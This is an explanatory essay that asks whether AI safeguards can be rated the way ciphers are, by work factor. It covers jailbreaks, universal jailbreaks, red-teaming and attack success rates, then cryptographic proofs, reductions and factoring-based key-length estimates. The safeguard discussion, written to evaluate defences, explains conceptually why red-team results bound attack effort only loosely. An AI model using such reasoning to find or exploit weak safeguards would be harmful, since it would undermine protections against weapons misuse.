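# Cryptographic security levels as a model for rating AI safeguards

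## What security levels and AI safeguards claim

A cryptographic security level is an estimate of how much work it would take to break a cipher, a digital signature or another scheme that protects information. Cryptographers state it in bits, publish the key lengths that correspond to each level, and retire a scheme when its level falls too low to resist current attackers. Companies that build large AI models seem to face a similar problem. They add safeguards to stop their models from giving serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and must then say how strong those safeguards are. Some developers and outside evaluators now express that strength in units of effort, such as hours of expert labour or dollars. This raises the question of whether AI safeguards could be rated the way ciphers are, and what evidence such a rating would need.

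### Work factor and bits of security

Work factor is the effort an attacker needs to defeat a protection, measured in operations, time or money. The IADC Lexicon's *Work Factor* entry, which takes its wording from a US government glossary, ties the estimate to an adversary "with specified expertise and resources". The estimate depends on the adversary because a locksmith and a novice will take very different amounts of time to open the same lock.

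A security level is the base-2 logarithm of the work required by the best known attack, so n bits of security means that the attack takes about 2^n operations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as a number associated with the operations needed to break an algorithm. In its key-management guidance, NIST allows only the values 80, 112, 128, 192 and 256, and notes that 80 is no longer enough. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit scheme takes 65,536 times as much work to break as a 112-bit one.

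If the best attack on a cipher with a 128-bit key is to try every key, the attacker has 2^128 keys to search, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A billion machines that each test a billion keys a second can test 10^18 keys a second. The full search then takes 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, or about 10^13 years, which is several hundred times the age of the universe. On average, the attacker finds the key halfway through, which is equivalent to shortening the key by one bit. Using hardware a thousand times faster is equivalent to shortening it by about ten bits, and the full search still takes about 10^10 years.

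Many attacks are quicker than a full search but succeed only some of the time. The usual rule is that an attack which takes time T and succeeds with chance e requires about T/e work in total, because the attacker can repeat it until it works. After N runs, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − e)^N, which becomes large once N reaches about 1/e. Lee's *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage* illustrates the rule with the two extreme attacks on an ideal key. Trying every key takes 2^128 steps and always works, while guessing once takes one step and works with chance 2^-128, so T/e is 2^128 for both. Likewise, an attack of 2^40 operations that succeeds one time in a million (about 2^-20) requires about 2^60 operations in total.

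The rule is only approximate. Exactly 1/e runs give the attacker just a 63% chance of success. *Bit Security as Computational Cost for Winning Games with High Probability*, by Watanabe and Yasunaga, defines the security level by the cost of winning with a probability such as 99%, which takes about 4.6/e runs and adds a little over two bits. The rule has a bigger problem with schemes where the attacker only has to tell two cases apart, such as real random numbers from imitations. A coin toss gets that right half the time, so only the excess over one half counts, and repetition builds up a small excess much more slowly than a small chance of outright success. For one standard kind of random-number generator, the usual formula gives only about half the bits that cryptographers expect. Researchers have proposed several repairs, but Lee admits that the field still has no well-accepted formal definition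 of the security level. Cryptographers manage well enough without one, but security levels are less precise than they look to outsiders.

### AI safeguards and how people test them

An AI safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. The most familiar kind is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. The developer may also add classifiers, which are separate programs that read each request or answer and block those they score as dangerous. Account monitoring works over a longer period and lets the developer close accounts with suspicious patterns of requests. A cipher's protection rests on a key, a secret number that the defender picks at random. The rest of the design can be public, so anyone can count the guesses an attacker might need. AI safeguards have no equivalent of a key. They have to judge what a request means, and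 an attacker can try anything a person could write. Nobody knows what share of those inputs would work.

A jailbreak is an input that gets past a safeguard. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker who finds one can use it for many questions or share it with many other people. Finding one is therefore closer to discovering a flaw in a cipher than to recovering one person's key by brute force, because a brute-force attacker has to repeat the work for each new key.

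Developers red-team a safeguard by having people or programs try to defeat it, so that they can find jailbreaks before attackers do. This naturally yields the hours the red team spent, what it found, and an attack success rate. Evaluators use "attack success rate" for both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds. The two can differ widely, because an attack that works on 5% of attempts may, if repeated, eventually get an answer to every request on the list. It also matters whether the red team used an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces, or only tried what had worked elsewhere.

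Putting an attack success rate straight into the T/e rule is sometimes reasonable, but the rule assumes that the attacker can try again with the same effort and that attempts are independent. Account monitoring can make a second attempt harder than the first, since the attacker may need a new account. Attempts are not independent either, because an input that has failed may keep failing for the same reason, and one that has worked will probably work again unless the developer changes something.

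Red-team results often become part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A safety case for a model with dangerous knowledge might rest on two premises: the expected attackers have a certain amount of skill, time and money, and getting past the safeguards takes more than that. The conclusion is that the remaining risk is acceptable. The second premise is a claim about work factor, and the argument is about as strong as the evidence for that claim.

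### An upper bound on the cheapest attack

Anyone who breaks a protection, or works out how much effort breaking it would take, sets an upper bound on the effort an attack requires. The easiest possible attack takes no more effort than the one now known, and it may take much less. This holds for both ciphers and chatbots. Watanabe and Yasunaga describe log2(T/e) for an attack as an upper bound on the security level, and explain that absolute bounds are hard to obtain because most schemes rest on hardness assumptions, which are unproven claims that nobody can solve a stated mathematical problem within a stated effort. NIST's *estimated maximum security strength* is an estimate of the largest strength a mechanism can attain, given assumptions about how people build and run it.

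For post-quantum schemes, which cryptographers design to resist quantum computers, NIST proposed broad strength categories instead of exact bit counts. It reasoned that security estimates for these schemes were more uncertain, because researchers might discover new quantum algorithms that lead to new attacks, and nobody could predict well how fast or expensive future quantum computers would be.

An evaluator who reports how many hours the best red team needed and a cryptographer who reports 128 bits are both describing how much work the best known attack takes. The most important difference is how much reason each field has to think that no attack requiring far less work exists. A cryptographer can point to years of public attempts to break the scheme and often to a reduction, a proof that breaking it would also solve a problem that mathematicians have long failed to solve. An AI evaluator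 can usually point only to a red team of limited size that worked for a limited time.

The effort needed to break a cipher always has a known upper bound, because trying every key is certain to work. A red team's failure to break an AI safeguard provides no such bound. It is evidence that the safeguard is hard to break, and the strength of that evidence depends on how good the red team was and whether it looked in the right places. If nobody breaks a safeguard in 500 hours, it doesn't follow that breaking it takes 500 hours. Only a successful attack could support that figure, and it would show only that breaking the safeguard takes at most 500 hours.

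### Where the comparison comes from

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for secure systems. They added two more from the analysis of physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers, one of which was work factor. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26^4, or 456,976, possibilities (about 19 bits). An attacker typing one guess every ten seconds at a terminal would need up to 53 days to try them all, and might well give up. An attacker whose computer makes a million guesses a second could try them all in under half a second.

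The effort needed to guess a password can be calculated because the possibilities can be listed and counted. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that many other protections do not allow this calculation, since defeating them by systematic attack may be logically impossible. If the computer checks every access correctly, an intruder cannot get in by repeated trying and must wait for a hardware fault or find a mistake in the implementation. They judged reliable estimates of how long either would take "very difficult to make". They also noted that in every penetration exercise they knew of on general-purpose systems, users had found ways to reach information they were not supposed to see.

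Reviewing the list, Smith (2012) found that most analysts had since accepted work factor, and that security people had enough experience with other kinds of flaw to apply it beyond passwords and keys. But he cautioned that work factors for different kinds of weakness often can't be compared. Guessing a key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server both involve trial and error, but they take different kinds of effort. Looking for a jailbreak is much more like looking for a mistake than like searching through keys. AI safeguards are arguably in a worse position than the systems of 1975, because a correct access check leaves an attacker nothing to find, whereas a safeguard that learned from examples has no fully correct state for its makers to aim at.

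The modern version of the comparison started with adversarial examples, which are inputs, often images, altered so that a classifier gets them wrong. Researchers published many defences against such inputs in the 2010s. David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, put the field in a table beside two older ones. Evans (2017), in *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces*, asked whether classifiers would ever be good enough to apply "crypto" standards to them. Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, compared the three fields by attack success probability, by how they describe the attacker, and by whether they expect proofs. A year later Carlini, in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, credited Evans for the success rates and added beside each the rate at which a protection counts as broken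 in that field.

| Field | Attack success rate (Carlini) | Counts as broken at (Carlini) | Proofs (Evans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 | required |
| Systems security | 2^-32 | 2^-20 | common |
| Machine learning | 2^-1 | 2^0 | "making progress?" |

The difference in standards is clearest in the column for broken protections, which gives the attacker's chance of success at which a protection counts as broken. In cryptography, the chance only has to double, from one absurdly small number to another. In systems security, it has to rise about four thousandfold, to one in a million. In machine learning, a defence still counts as secure when half of attacks succeed, and as broken only when all of them do. The figures are round and partly a joke, and they concern image classifiers, years before anyone was selling chatbot safeguards, but they do show how far apart the standards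 were.

Carlini asked whether machine-learning security was where cryptography was in the 1990s, with the worst behind it. He thought maybe not, and suggested it was at an earlier stage: "We are crypto pre-Shannon". In the 1940s, the mathematician Claude Shannon gave secrecy an exact definition, which made it possible to prove things about it. Carlini's complaint is therefore about missing definitions as well as weak defences. In *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Evans (2019) lists how cryptographers specify what attackers see, what they may do and what resources they have, asks whether machine learning could ever be as precise, and then takes up Carlini's phrase. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier accepts the analogy with cryptography only up to a point, because machine learning "is not anywhere near as mathematically sound".

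Carlini repeated the comparison in 2021 in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* and reached a similar verdict. He reported that he and his colleagues had tested thirteen defences from leading conferences of 2018 to 2020 and broken all of them, reducing the classifiers' accuracy under attack to roughly zero. Each defence had looked stronger under its developers' own attacks, as expected when a test gives only a loose upper bound on robustness.

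However, the success probabilities in the table do not measure how much work an attack takes. The heading Evans used in 2017 was about random guessing, and 2^-128 is indeed the chance that one blind guess at a 128-bit key is right. Such a guess takes almost no work, so T is about 1 and T/e is about 2^128. The machine-learning figure of one half describes an attacker who may already have done a lot of computation. The rule then gives 2T, which is one bit more than the work of a single attempt, but the table does not give T. The defence is worthless if an attempt takes a second, though a success rate of one half might be quite respectable if an attempt takes an expert a month.

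T also depends on the attack, not just the defence. Evans reported how many queries an attacker needed to find adversarial examples for 1% of a set of a thousand images, against a classifier trained to resist them. Taking the images in random order required about 24,054 queries on average. A better-planned attack on the same classifier required about 20, a difference of ten bits.

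## Proofs and hardness assumptions in cryptography

Almost any cipher could also turn out to be breakable with less computation than expected, because its security level describes only the best attack found so far. For a few schemes, mathematicians have proved that this cannot happen. For most others, they have shown that an unexpectedly efficient attack on the scheme would provide an unexpectedly efficient way to solve some simpler problem that many people have already tried to solve.

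### Secrecy without assumptions

The one-time pad is the best-known scheme that needs no assumption about the attacker's computing power. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message. The sender adds the key to the message, bit by bit or letter by letter, to produce the ciphertext, and the receiver subtracts the key to recover the message. Shannon proved that an eavesdropper learns nothing about the message from the ciphertext except its length. A five-letter ciphertext has 26^5, or 11,881,376, possible keys, and trying all of them produces every five-letter string exactly once. The list includes both ENTER and LEAVE, and the attacker cannot tell which, if either, is the real message, however fast their computer is.

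The drawback is that the key must be as long as all the messages the two parties will ever exchange. They can use each part of it only once, because subtracting one ciphertext from another made with the same key cancels the key out. Naor noted in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) that the other exceptions are also rather special. They are authentication with a one-time key, and joint computations in which most participants are honest and have private channels. Under Lee's definition, schemes of this kind have infinitely many bits of security.

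Practical ciphers use a short key for many messages. An attacker with unlimited time could try every key and recognise the right one, so these ciphers can be secure only against attackers with limited computation. Nobody has proved that any of them is secure even against these attackers. A proof would settle the open problem of whether P equals NP, so cryptographers instead assume that certain problems are hard.

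Some schemes have statistical security, which means that even an attacker with unlimited computing power has only a tiny advantage. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu (2024), in *Bit Security*, report that designers usually consider 80 bits of statistical security more than acceptable, but want at least 128 bits where security depends on limits to the attacker's computing power, because somebody may find a faster attack.

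### A reduction step by step

*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) divides a security proof into four parts: an exact description of the scheme, a definition of the attacker's goal and powers, the assumptions, and an argument that if an attacker succeeded, one of the assumptions would be false. A standard textbook example is encryption built from a pseudorandom function.

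The function F takes a secret key k and a 128-bit input, and returns a 128-bit output. To encrypt a 128-bit message m, the sender picks a random 128-bit number r, computes F_k(r), and sends r along with F_k(r) ⊕ m, where ⊕ adds two strings bit by bit without carrying. The receiver also knows k, so he can recompute F_k(r) and remove it. Because the sender picks a new r each time, the same short key in effect gives a fresh pad, F_k(r), for every message.

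The assumption is that F is pseudorandom, which is defined by a test. A sealed box contains either F with a random secret key or a truly random function, whose output for each new input is decided by coin tosses. A program may submit inputs and read the outputs, and must then guess which function is inside. Its advantage is the probability that it guesses F when the box contains F, minus the probability that it guesses F when the box contains the random function. F is pseudorandom if no program that runs within time t has an advantage above some tiny number ε.

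The attacker's goal is also defined as a game. The attacker, A, can ask for encryptions of q messages of its choice. It then submits two more messages, and a challenger encrypts one of them, chosen by a fair coin toss, and returns the ciphertext. A has to say which message was encrypted. A random guess is right half the time, so suppose that A succeeds with probability 1/2 + δ.

The reduction turns A into a program D that tries to identify the function in the box:

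1. D runs A and plays the challenger. Whenever A asks for the encryption of a message m, D picks a random r, submits it to the box, reads the output y, and gives A the pair r and y ⊕ m.
2. When A submits its two final messages, D tosses a coin and encrypts one of them in the same way.
3. If A names the right message, D answers "F". Otherwise D answers "random function".

If the box contains F, A is playing exactly the game it is good at, and names the right message with probability 1/2 + δ. If the box contains a random function, the pad on the final message consists of fresh coin tosses. That makes it a one-time pad, and A can only guess. The one exception is when the final r happens to match an earlier one, because A can then work out the pad. With q earlier messages, the chance of a match is at most q/2^128, so A succeeds with probability at most 1/2 + q/2^128. D's advantage is therefore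 at least δ − q/2^128. By assumption it can't exceed ε, which gives

δ ≤ ε + q/2^128.

For 2^32 messages, about four billion, the last term is 2^-96, and D takes barely longer than A. The proof therefore loses almost no security, because anyone who could tell the two messages apart could also tell F from a random function almost as well and in almost the same time.

### What a loose proof guarantees

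In other reductions, the solver does much more work than the attacker it is built from. Suppose the attacker takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the solver takes time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′. Koblitz and Menezes define the tightness gap as T′ε/(Tε′), which is the solver's total work, T′/ε′, divided by the attacker's, T/ε.

If the gap is 2^40, the solver does 2^40 times as much work as the attacker. Suppose solving the hard problem takes at least 2^128 operations. The attacker then needs at least 2^128/2^40 = 2^88 operations, so the proof guarantees only 88 bits of security. The billion machines that would need 10^13 years to search every 128-bit key could perform 2^88 operations in about ten years. A designer who wants a guarantee of 128 bits needs a problem with 168 bits of security, which means longer keys and slower computation.

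The 88 bits are a lower bound, and breaking the scheme may take 2^128 operations or more. If the assumption holds, the true security level lies between that bound and the level set by the best known attack. A red team that breaks an AI safeguard provides only an upper bound.

Hybrid arguments are a common source of loss. In a hybrid argument, the prover moves from one situation to another in n small changes. An attacker who can tell the first situation from the last must be able to tell at least one neighbouring pair apart, but perhaps with only 1/n of the advantage. An argument with a million steps therefore loses about 20 bits by the usual formula.

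Sometimes the loss reflects a real weakness. *Another Look at Tightness* (Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar, 2011) examines message authentication codes, short tags that let a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone altered it. The natural proof for a system with many users loses a factor equal to the number of users, and an attack exists that gains the same factor over the fastest general attack on a single user. With a billion users, that factor is about 30 bits.

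### What makes an assumption usable

A reduction is useful only if its assumption is easier to judge than the scheme. Naor gives the example of a cryptographer, Alice, who invents a signature scheme and assumes that forging a signature remains hard for someone who has already seen many genuine ones. Her colleague Bob wonders whether this is any weaker than assuming that the scheme is secure; if it isn't, the proof is circular.

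The assumption must first be stated precisely. In Naor's version, no program running within time t solves problems of size n with probability above ε. For factoring, the program receives the product of two random n-bit primes and must find the primes.

If the assumption is false, it should also be possible to show this publicly. Naor's test is whether someone can publish a challenge that an attacker could solve and anyone could check. Factoring nearly passes as it stands, because a person who claims to have factored a published number can reveal the primes for others to multiply. A program that can factor only one product in a million might make the assumption false, but it would almost certainly fail on a single published number. Naor's solution is to let the solver choose among roughly 1/ε numbers, so that an easy one is likely to be among them.

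He grades assumptions by how much work the checking takes:

| Grade | Work to check a claimed break | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | grows with log(1/ε) | factoring |
| Falsifiable | grows with 1/ε | inverting the RSA function |
| Somewhat falsifiable | may include running the attacker's program | security of a typical block cipher or signature scheme |
| None of these | no known test | "knowledge of exponent" |

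For ε = 2^-40, log(1/ε) is 40, while 1/ε is about a trillion. The assumption in the last row is that anyone who produces a certain pair of numbers must know the secret exponent that links them. To refute it, a critic would have to show that no program could extract the exponent from whoever produced the pair, and nobody knows how to do that.

A developer can also publish a challenge for an AI safeguard, but somebody has to judge whether the model's answer would really help a person do harm. There is no simple calculation for checking this, as there is for checking a factorization by multiplying the two primes.

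Finally, a usable assumption has a size parameter that increases the attacker's work far faster than the user's. NIST estimates that a 1,024-bit RSA key provides about 80 bits of security and a 3,072-bit key about 128. Tripling the length therefore multiplies the attacker's work by 2^48, or about 280 trillion, while the key owner's work grows about 27-fold with ordinary multiplication methods. Cryptographers can therefore respond to faster computers by lengthening the key. An AI developer can train a larger classifier on more examples, but has no comparable rule for how much longer an attacker would then need.

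### Micciancio and Walter's definition of bit security

The usual formula, log2(T/ε), gives odd results when the attacker has to tell two cases apart, as in both games above. Daniele Micciancio and Michael Walter proposed a repair in 2018. They let the attacker answer "don't know". If β is the probability of a right answer and β̄ the probability of a wrong one, the attacker's advantage, as Micciancio and Schultz-Wu restate it, is

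(β − β̄)²/(β + β̄).

Bit security is the smallest value of log2(T/advantage) over all attackers. For problems such as finding a key or forging a signature, T/advantage reduces to the usual T/ε.

Under the new formula, an attacker that always answers and is right 51% of the time has an advantage of (0.51 − 0.49)², or 0.0004. An attacker that answers only 2% of the time but is always right has an advantage of 0.02²/0.02, or 0.02. If the second attacker tossed a coin whenever it didn't know, it would also be right 51% of the time, so the usual formula rates the two equally. The new formula rates the second attacker, which knows when it is right, as 50 times better, a difference of nearly six bits. That seems correct, because a few certain answers are worth much more than answers to every question that are only slightly better than chance.

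Squaring the advantage also solves the puzzle about random-number generators. A simple test has an advantage of about 2^-64 against a generator with a 128-bit seed. The square is about 2^-128, so the new formula gives about 128 bits instead of 64. However, squaring also doubles the number of bits lost in a hybrid argument, so a million steps now lose about 40 bits instead of 20.

Lee objects that part of the general definition has no intuitive meaning, and that it doesn't cover the standard game for forging signatures, in which the attacker's earlier requests affect what counts as a win. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu in effect reply that the definition is robust for the two-case problems that need it most. It gives the same levels even if attackers may report any degree of confidence, and they prove it equivalent to Watanabe and Yasunaga's rival definition for these problems. Cryptographers may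 still disagree about how best to write the definition, but for two-case problems the choice no longer halves the security level.

### AES has no reduction

In practice, the function F in the encryption example is usually AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. AES only approximates a random function, because it never gives two inputs the same output and a random function occasionally does. After 2^32 messages, this difference gives D an advantage of about 2^-65. The proof is still useful, because designers can use terms like this one to work out how many messages they can safely encrypt before changing the key.

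But the proof assumes that AES behaves like a random function, and no one has reduced that assumption to a simpler problem. Naor observed that AES and its predecessor DES do not seem to yield any assumption simpler than "this scheme is secure", which is the answer that worried Bob. Designers can build ciphers based on factoring, but those run several orders of magnitude slower. Naor called finding an efficient block cipher with a good public challenge the most outstanding problem his approach raised.

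Neither AES nor an AI safeguard has been proved secure. The case for AES rests on years of failed attacks, much as the case for a safeguard rests on red teaming. But AES has an exact public specification, a known number of possible keys, and a definition of a break that leaves nothing to judgement. Researchers can also test it on their own computers as often as they like, without anyone's permission, and it doesn't change between tests. Failed attacks on AES are therefore much stronger evidence of security than the same number of failed attacks on a safeguard that only its developer can inspect.

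### The dispute over loose proofs

Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and frequently produces misleading papers. They have continued to make this criticism, and some of their best examples concern loose proofs.

One example is a random-number generator based on factoring. Its security proof shows that the user can safely take a certain number of bits from each step as the modulus grows large. Other researchers took this to mean that 9 bits per step would be safe with a 768-bit modulus. When Koblitz and Menezes put those values into the best exact bounds, one of the bounds covered only attackers with a hugely negative running time, so it guaranteed no security against real attackers.

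Another example is HMAC, a widely used message authentication code. In 2006 Mihir Bellare published a proof for a close relative of HMAC and concluded that it was secure up to about 2^44 queries with one common hash function and 2^60 with another. Koblitz and Menezes found that the reduction used a pair of messages that must exist but that nobody could feasibly find. The assumption therefore had to hold even against attackers who are given such a pair, and they do much better than attackers without one. Koblitz and Menezes's corrected figures were at most 2^22 and 2^30, which removed half the bits from the guarantee but did not provide an attack on HMAC. Bellare replied that proofs with exact bounds inherently allow such hints and that he had expected readers to know this, which defends the theorem but doesn't restore the original figures.

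A large gap may disappear with a better proof or a somewhat stronger assumption, or there may be convincing informal reasons to ignore it. At worst, it may reflect a real attack, as it did for authentication codes with many users. Koblitz and Menezes argue that nobody should dismiss the gap until someone has ruled this out. In *Another Look at Tightness II*, Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2017) complain that leading researchers often fail to take the question seriously, even for protocols of practical importance.

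Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, gives the sharpest reply, calling the claims in the online version of the original critique "utterly wrong". He argues that designers can't rely on intuition, because an attacker acts after the design is finished and looks for whatever the designer failed to imagine. He also argues that simple assumptions are easier to judge than whole systems, and that when a scheme with a proof fails, the usual cause is a bad definition of security. For example, if a definition requires only that an attacker cannot find the key, a scheme that ignores its key and sends the message unencrypted would satisfy it. Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, is more conciliatory. He warns that breaking one assumption can reduce trust in others, but argues that provable security remains sound if people choose their assumptions with care.

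Goldreich is persuasive on why proofs are worth having, and his critics largely agree. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs rule out whole classes of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest, and that a failed attempt at a proof may point to a weakness. The two sides disagree less about loose proofs than their tone suggests, since Goldreich also wants authors to state how much security is lost in a reduction. But Koblitz and Menezes report that standards bodies generally don't allow for this loss, known as the tightness gap, when they recommend key sizes. A stated security level of 128 bits therefore usually comes from the best known attack, even when a proof exists, and the level the proof guarantees may be much lower.

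### What proofs leave out

A proof covers a scheme as written, which may differ from the one people use. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof for a method Bluetooth devices use to agree on a secret key. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann announced an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. In this method, the devices send each other points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and the owner then compares short numbers on the two screens to check that nobody has interfered. Lindell's version computed these numbers from both coordinates of each point, but the real one used only the first. An attacker could change the second coordinates unnoticed, and one time in four both devices ended up with a key that the attacker knew.

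Machine-checked proofs have the same limitation. Researchers had analysed TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic, by hand and with automated tools. But in March 2019 Drucker and Gueron found an attack that uses one of its modes to mislead a party about who it is communicating with.

Other attacks exploit the device that runs the scheme. The time a chip takes, the power it draws or the error messages it returns can reveal parts of a key, and the usual definitions of security don't cover these leaks. Fixing one leak can open another. For example, programmers sometimes add dummy steps so that every key bit takes the same time to process. But an attacker who can make the chip malfunction may then learn which steps were dummies, because an error in a dummy step doesn't change the result.

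A red team that attacks a working chatbot tests the model, the classifiers and the surrounding code together, so it can find mistakes that a cryptographic proof would miss. Naor hoped that cryptographers would eventually make falsifiable assumptions about hardware and human users as well, and use them to prove systems secure.

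## Attack records and key-length estimates

Recommended key lengths are based mainly on the results of attacks. Researchers run the best known attack on a key small enough to break, record how much computing it took, and use a formula to estimate the work for the larger keys in everyday use. Nadia Heninger, whose team set a factoring record in 2020, explains in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that nobody can keep key-size recommendations up to date without regular records like this.

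The best practical attack on AES is to try every key, so a 128-bit key gives about 128 bits of security. RSA keys have to be much longer, because anyone who can factor the public number in the key can work out the private part, and factoring is far faster than trying every key. Factoring a 2,048-bit number by trial division would take about 2^1024 steps, but the best known method takes roughly 2^110.

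### How the number field sieve works

That method is the number field sieve. Like several older methods, it looks for two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number to factor. N then divides (x − y)(x + y), and often one prime factor of N divides x − y while the other divides x + y. For N = 91, the squares of 10 and 3 both leave a remainder of 9, and 10 − 3 and 10 + 3 give the factors 7 and 13.

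Nobody could find such a pair by luck for a number hundreds of digits long, so the sieve builds one. In outline, it collects "relations", which come from numbers that factor completely into small primes. It then looks for a set of relations in which every small prime appears an even number of times, because the product of such a set is a square.

In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, used the sieve to factor RSA-260, an 862-bit number from a public challenge that began in 1991. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, he collected 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct. To find the right combination, he solved a system of equations with 656 million rows. The factorization took about 4,900 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), and more than three quarters of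 that time was spent collecting relations.

The running time for a number N is about

exp((c + o(1)) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)), with c = (64/9)^(1/3) ≈ 1.923.

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The o(1) term stands for lower-order corrections that shrink towards zero as N grows, and nobody knows exactly how large they are for any particular N. The usual practice is to leave these out, use the formula only for ratios, and take the starting point from a real computation.

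### From 829 bits to 2,048

Key-length estimates usually start from RSA-250, an 829-bit number that Heninger's team factored in 2020. The factoring took about 2,700 core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year.

| Quantity | 829 bits | 2,048 bits |
|---|---|---|
| ln N | 574.6 | 1,419.6 |
| (ln N)^(1/3) | 8.314 | 11.239 |
| (ln ln N)^(2/3) | 3.430 | 3.749 |
| Exponent (product of the last two rows and 1.923) | 54.84 | 81.02 |

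The exponents differ by about 26.2, so the larger number takes e^26.2 times as much work, which is about 2.3 × 10^11, or 2^37.8. Multiplying by 2,700 core-years gives about 6 × 10^14 core-years, or more than 600,000 years on a billion cores.

This work can be expressed in bits by counting processor cycles. If a core runs at two billion cycles a second, 2,700 core-years is about 2^67 cycles, and the 2,048-bit number would take about 2^105. The same method gives 540,000 core-years for a 1,024-bit key, which is within the range of 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years given in Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026).

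The lower-order terms could move these results by several bits. The ratio between 829 and 2,048 bits would grow by two bits if they added 0.1 to the constant c at both sizes, and by six if they added it only at 2,048 bits. Short extrapolations are safer, and researchers can check them. Before Lu published his method, Thomé, who worked on RSA-250, said in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that he expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250. The formula gives a factor of 2.6.

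RSA-260 held the record only briefly. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* reports that Stephen Weis, a security engineer at the AI company Anthropic, factored the 896-bit RSA-896 the same month.

| Number | Year | Reported work | Remaining ratio to 2,048 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 (768 bits) | 2009 | under 2,000 core-years | 2^40.4 |
| RSA-250 (829 bits) | 2020 | 2,700 core-years | 2^37.8 |
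| RSA-260 (862 bits) | 2026 | about 13 GPU-years | 2^36.4 |
| RSA-896 (896 bits) | 2026 | about 30 GPU-years | 2^35.0 |

Both 2026 records used existing algorithms. The two engineers moved open-source software onto graphics processors with help from AI coding systems, and Lu estimates that this made the relation-collecting stage about ten times cheaper than in the best earlier public work, a gain of a little over three bits from engineering alone. Lu's computation cost the equivalent of about $414,000. By the formula, breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost 78 times as much, or about $32 million, which a government could easily afford. Breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost about 4 × 10^16 dollars, hundreds of times the world's annual output.

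Attack records can be used to estimate key lengths because the same attack runs on small and large keys, and the computation it needs grows with key size in a known way. Without such a rule for AI classifiers, nobody can use the effort of breaking a small one to estimate the effort of breaking a large one.

### NIST's table of equivalent strengths

In its key-management guidance, NIST lists the key sizes it considers about equally hard to break with ordinary computers. The last column below, which is not from NIST, applies the sieve formula to the RSA-250 record and counts work in processor cycles.

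| Security level (bits) | Symmetric cipher | RSA key (bits) | Elliptic-curve key (bits) | RSA level extrapolated from RSA-250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or less | two-key Triple DES | 1,024 | 160–223 | 75 |
| 112 | three-key Triple DES | 2,048 | 224–255 | 105 |
| 128 | AES-128 | 3,072 | 256–383 | 127 |
| 192 | AES-192 | 7,680 | 384–511 | 191 |
| 256 | AES-256 | 15,360 | 512 or more | 257 |

Elliptic-curve keys can be much shorter than RSA keys used in the same kinds of systems, because the number of steps in the best known general attack on an elliptic-curve key is about the square root of the number of possible keys. An n-bit key therefore gives about n/2 bits of security.

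For 2,048-bit RSA, the estimate from the record is 105 bits, while NIST assigns 112. Part of the difference is rounding, since NIST allows only a few levels. In separate guidance for testing laboratories, NIST adjusts the sieve formula so that a 1,024-bit key gets exactly 80 bits. The adjusted formula gives 110 bits for a 2,048-bit key. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, gets 107 from a similar formula. The estimates differ by up to seven bits, or a factor of 128 in work, but this makes no practical difference while attacks at all of these levels are far out of reach.

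The choice of unit matters about as much. Testing one AES key takes a processor many cycles, so the sieve's total would be lower if cryptographers counted it in key tests. On the other hand, key search needs almost no memory and splits easily among separate machines, while the sieve ends with a huge system of equations that closely connected machines must solve together. A dollar therefore buys fewer useful cycles for the sieve. The close match in the bottom rows also deserves little weight, since nobody has tested the formula anywhere near 15,360 bits.

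The draft revision of *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) includes NIST's broad categories for post-quantum schemes as well as the bit levels.

### Lenstra and Verheul's model

This kind of table describes the present, but keys often have to protect data for decades. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul proposed a way to calculate an adequate key length for any future year.

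They began with a judgement that DES, with its 56-bit key, was adequate for commercial use in 1982. A key is adequate in some later year if breaking it is as far out of reach then as breaking DES was in 1982. They assumed that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every 18 months, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. A symmetric key needs one more bit for each doubling, so for year y

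bits = 56 + (y − 1982)/1.5 + (y − 1982)/10.

For 2010, 28 years of cheaper computing add 18.7 bits and growing budgets add 2.8. The total is 77.5, which rounds up to 78.

For RSA, Lenstra and Verheul also assumed that better factoring methods would halve the work every 18 months. They started from the 512-bit number that researchers had factored in 1999 and used the sieve formula to calculate how long a key needed to be in later years, which gave 1,369 bits for 2010. Under the same assumptions, a 1,024-bit key was adequate only until about 2002, and a 2,048-bit key until about 2022.

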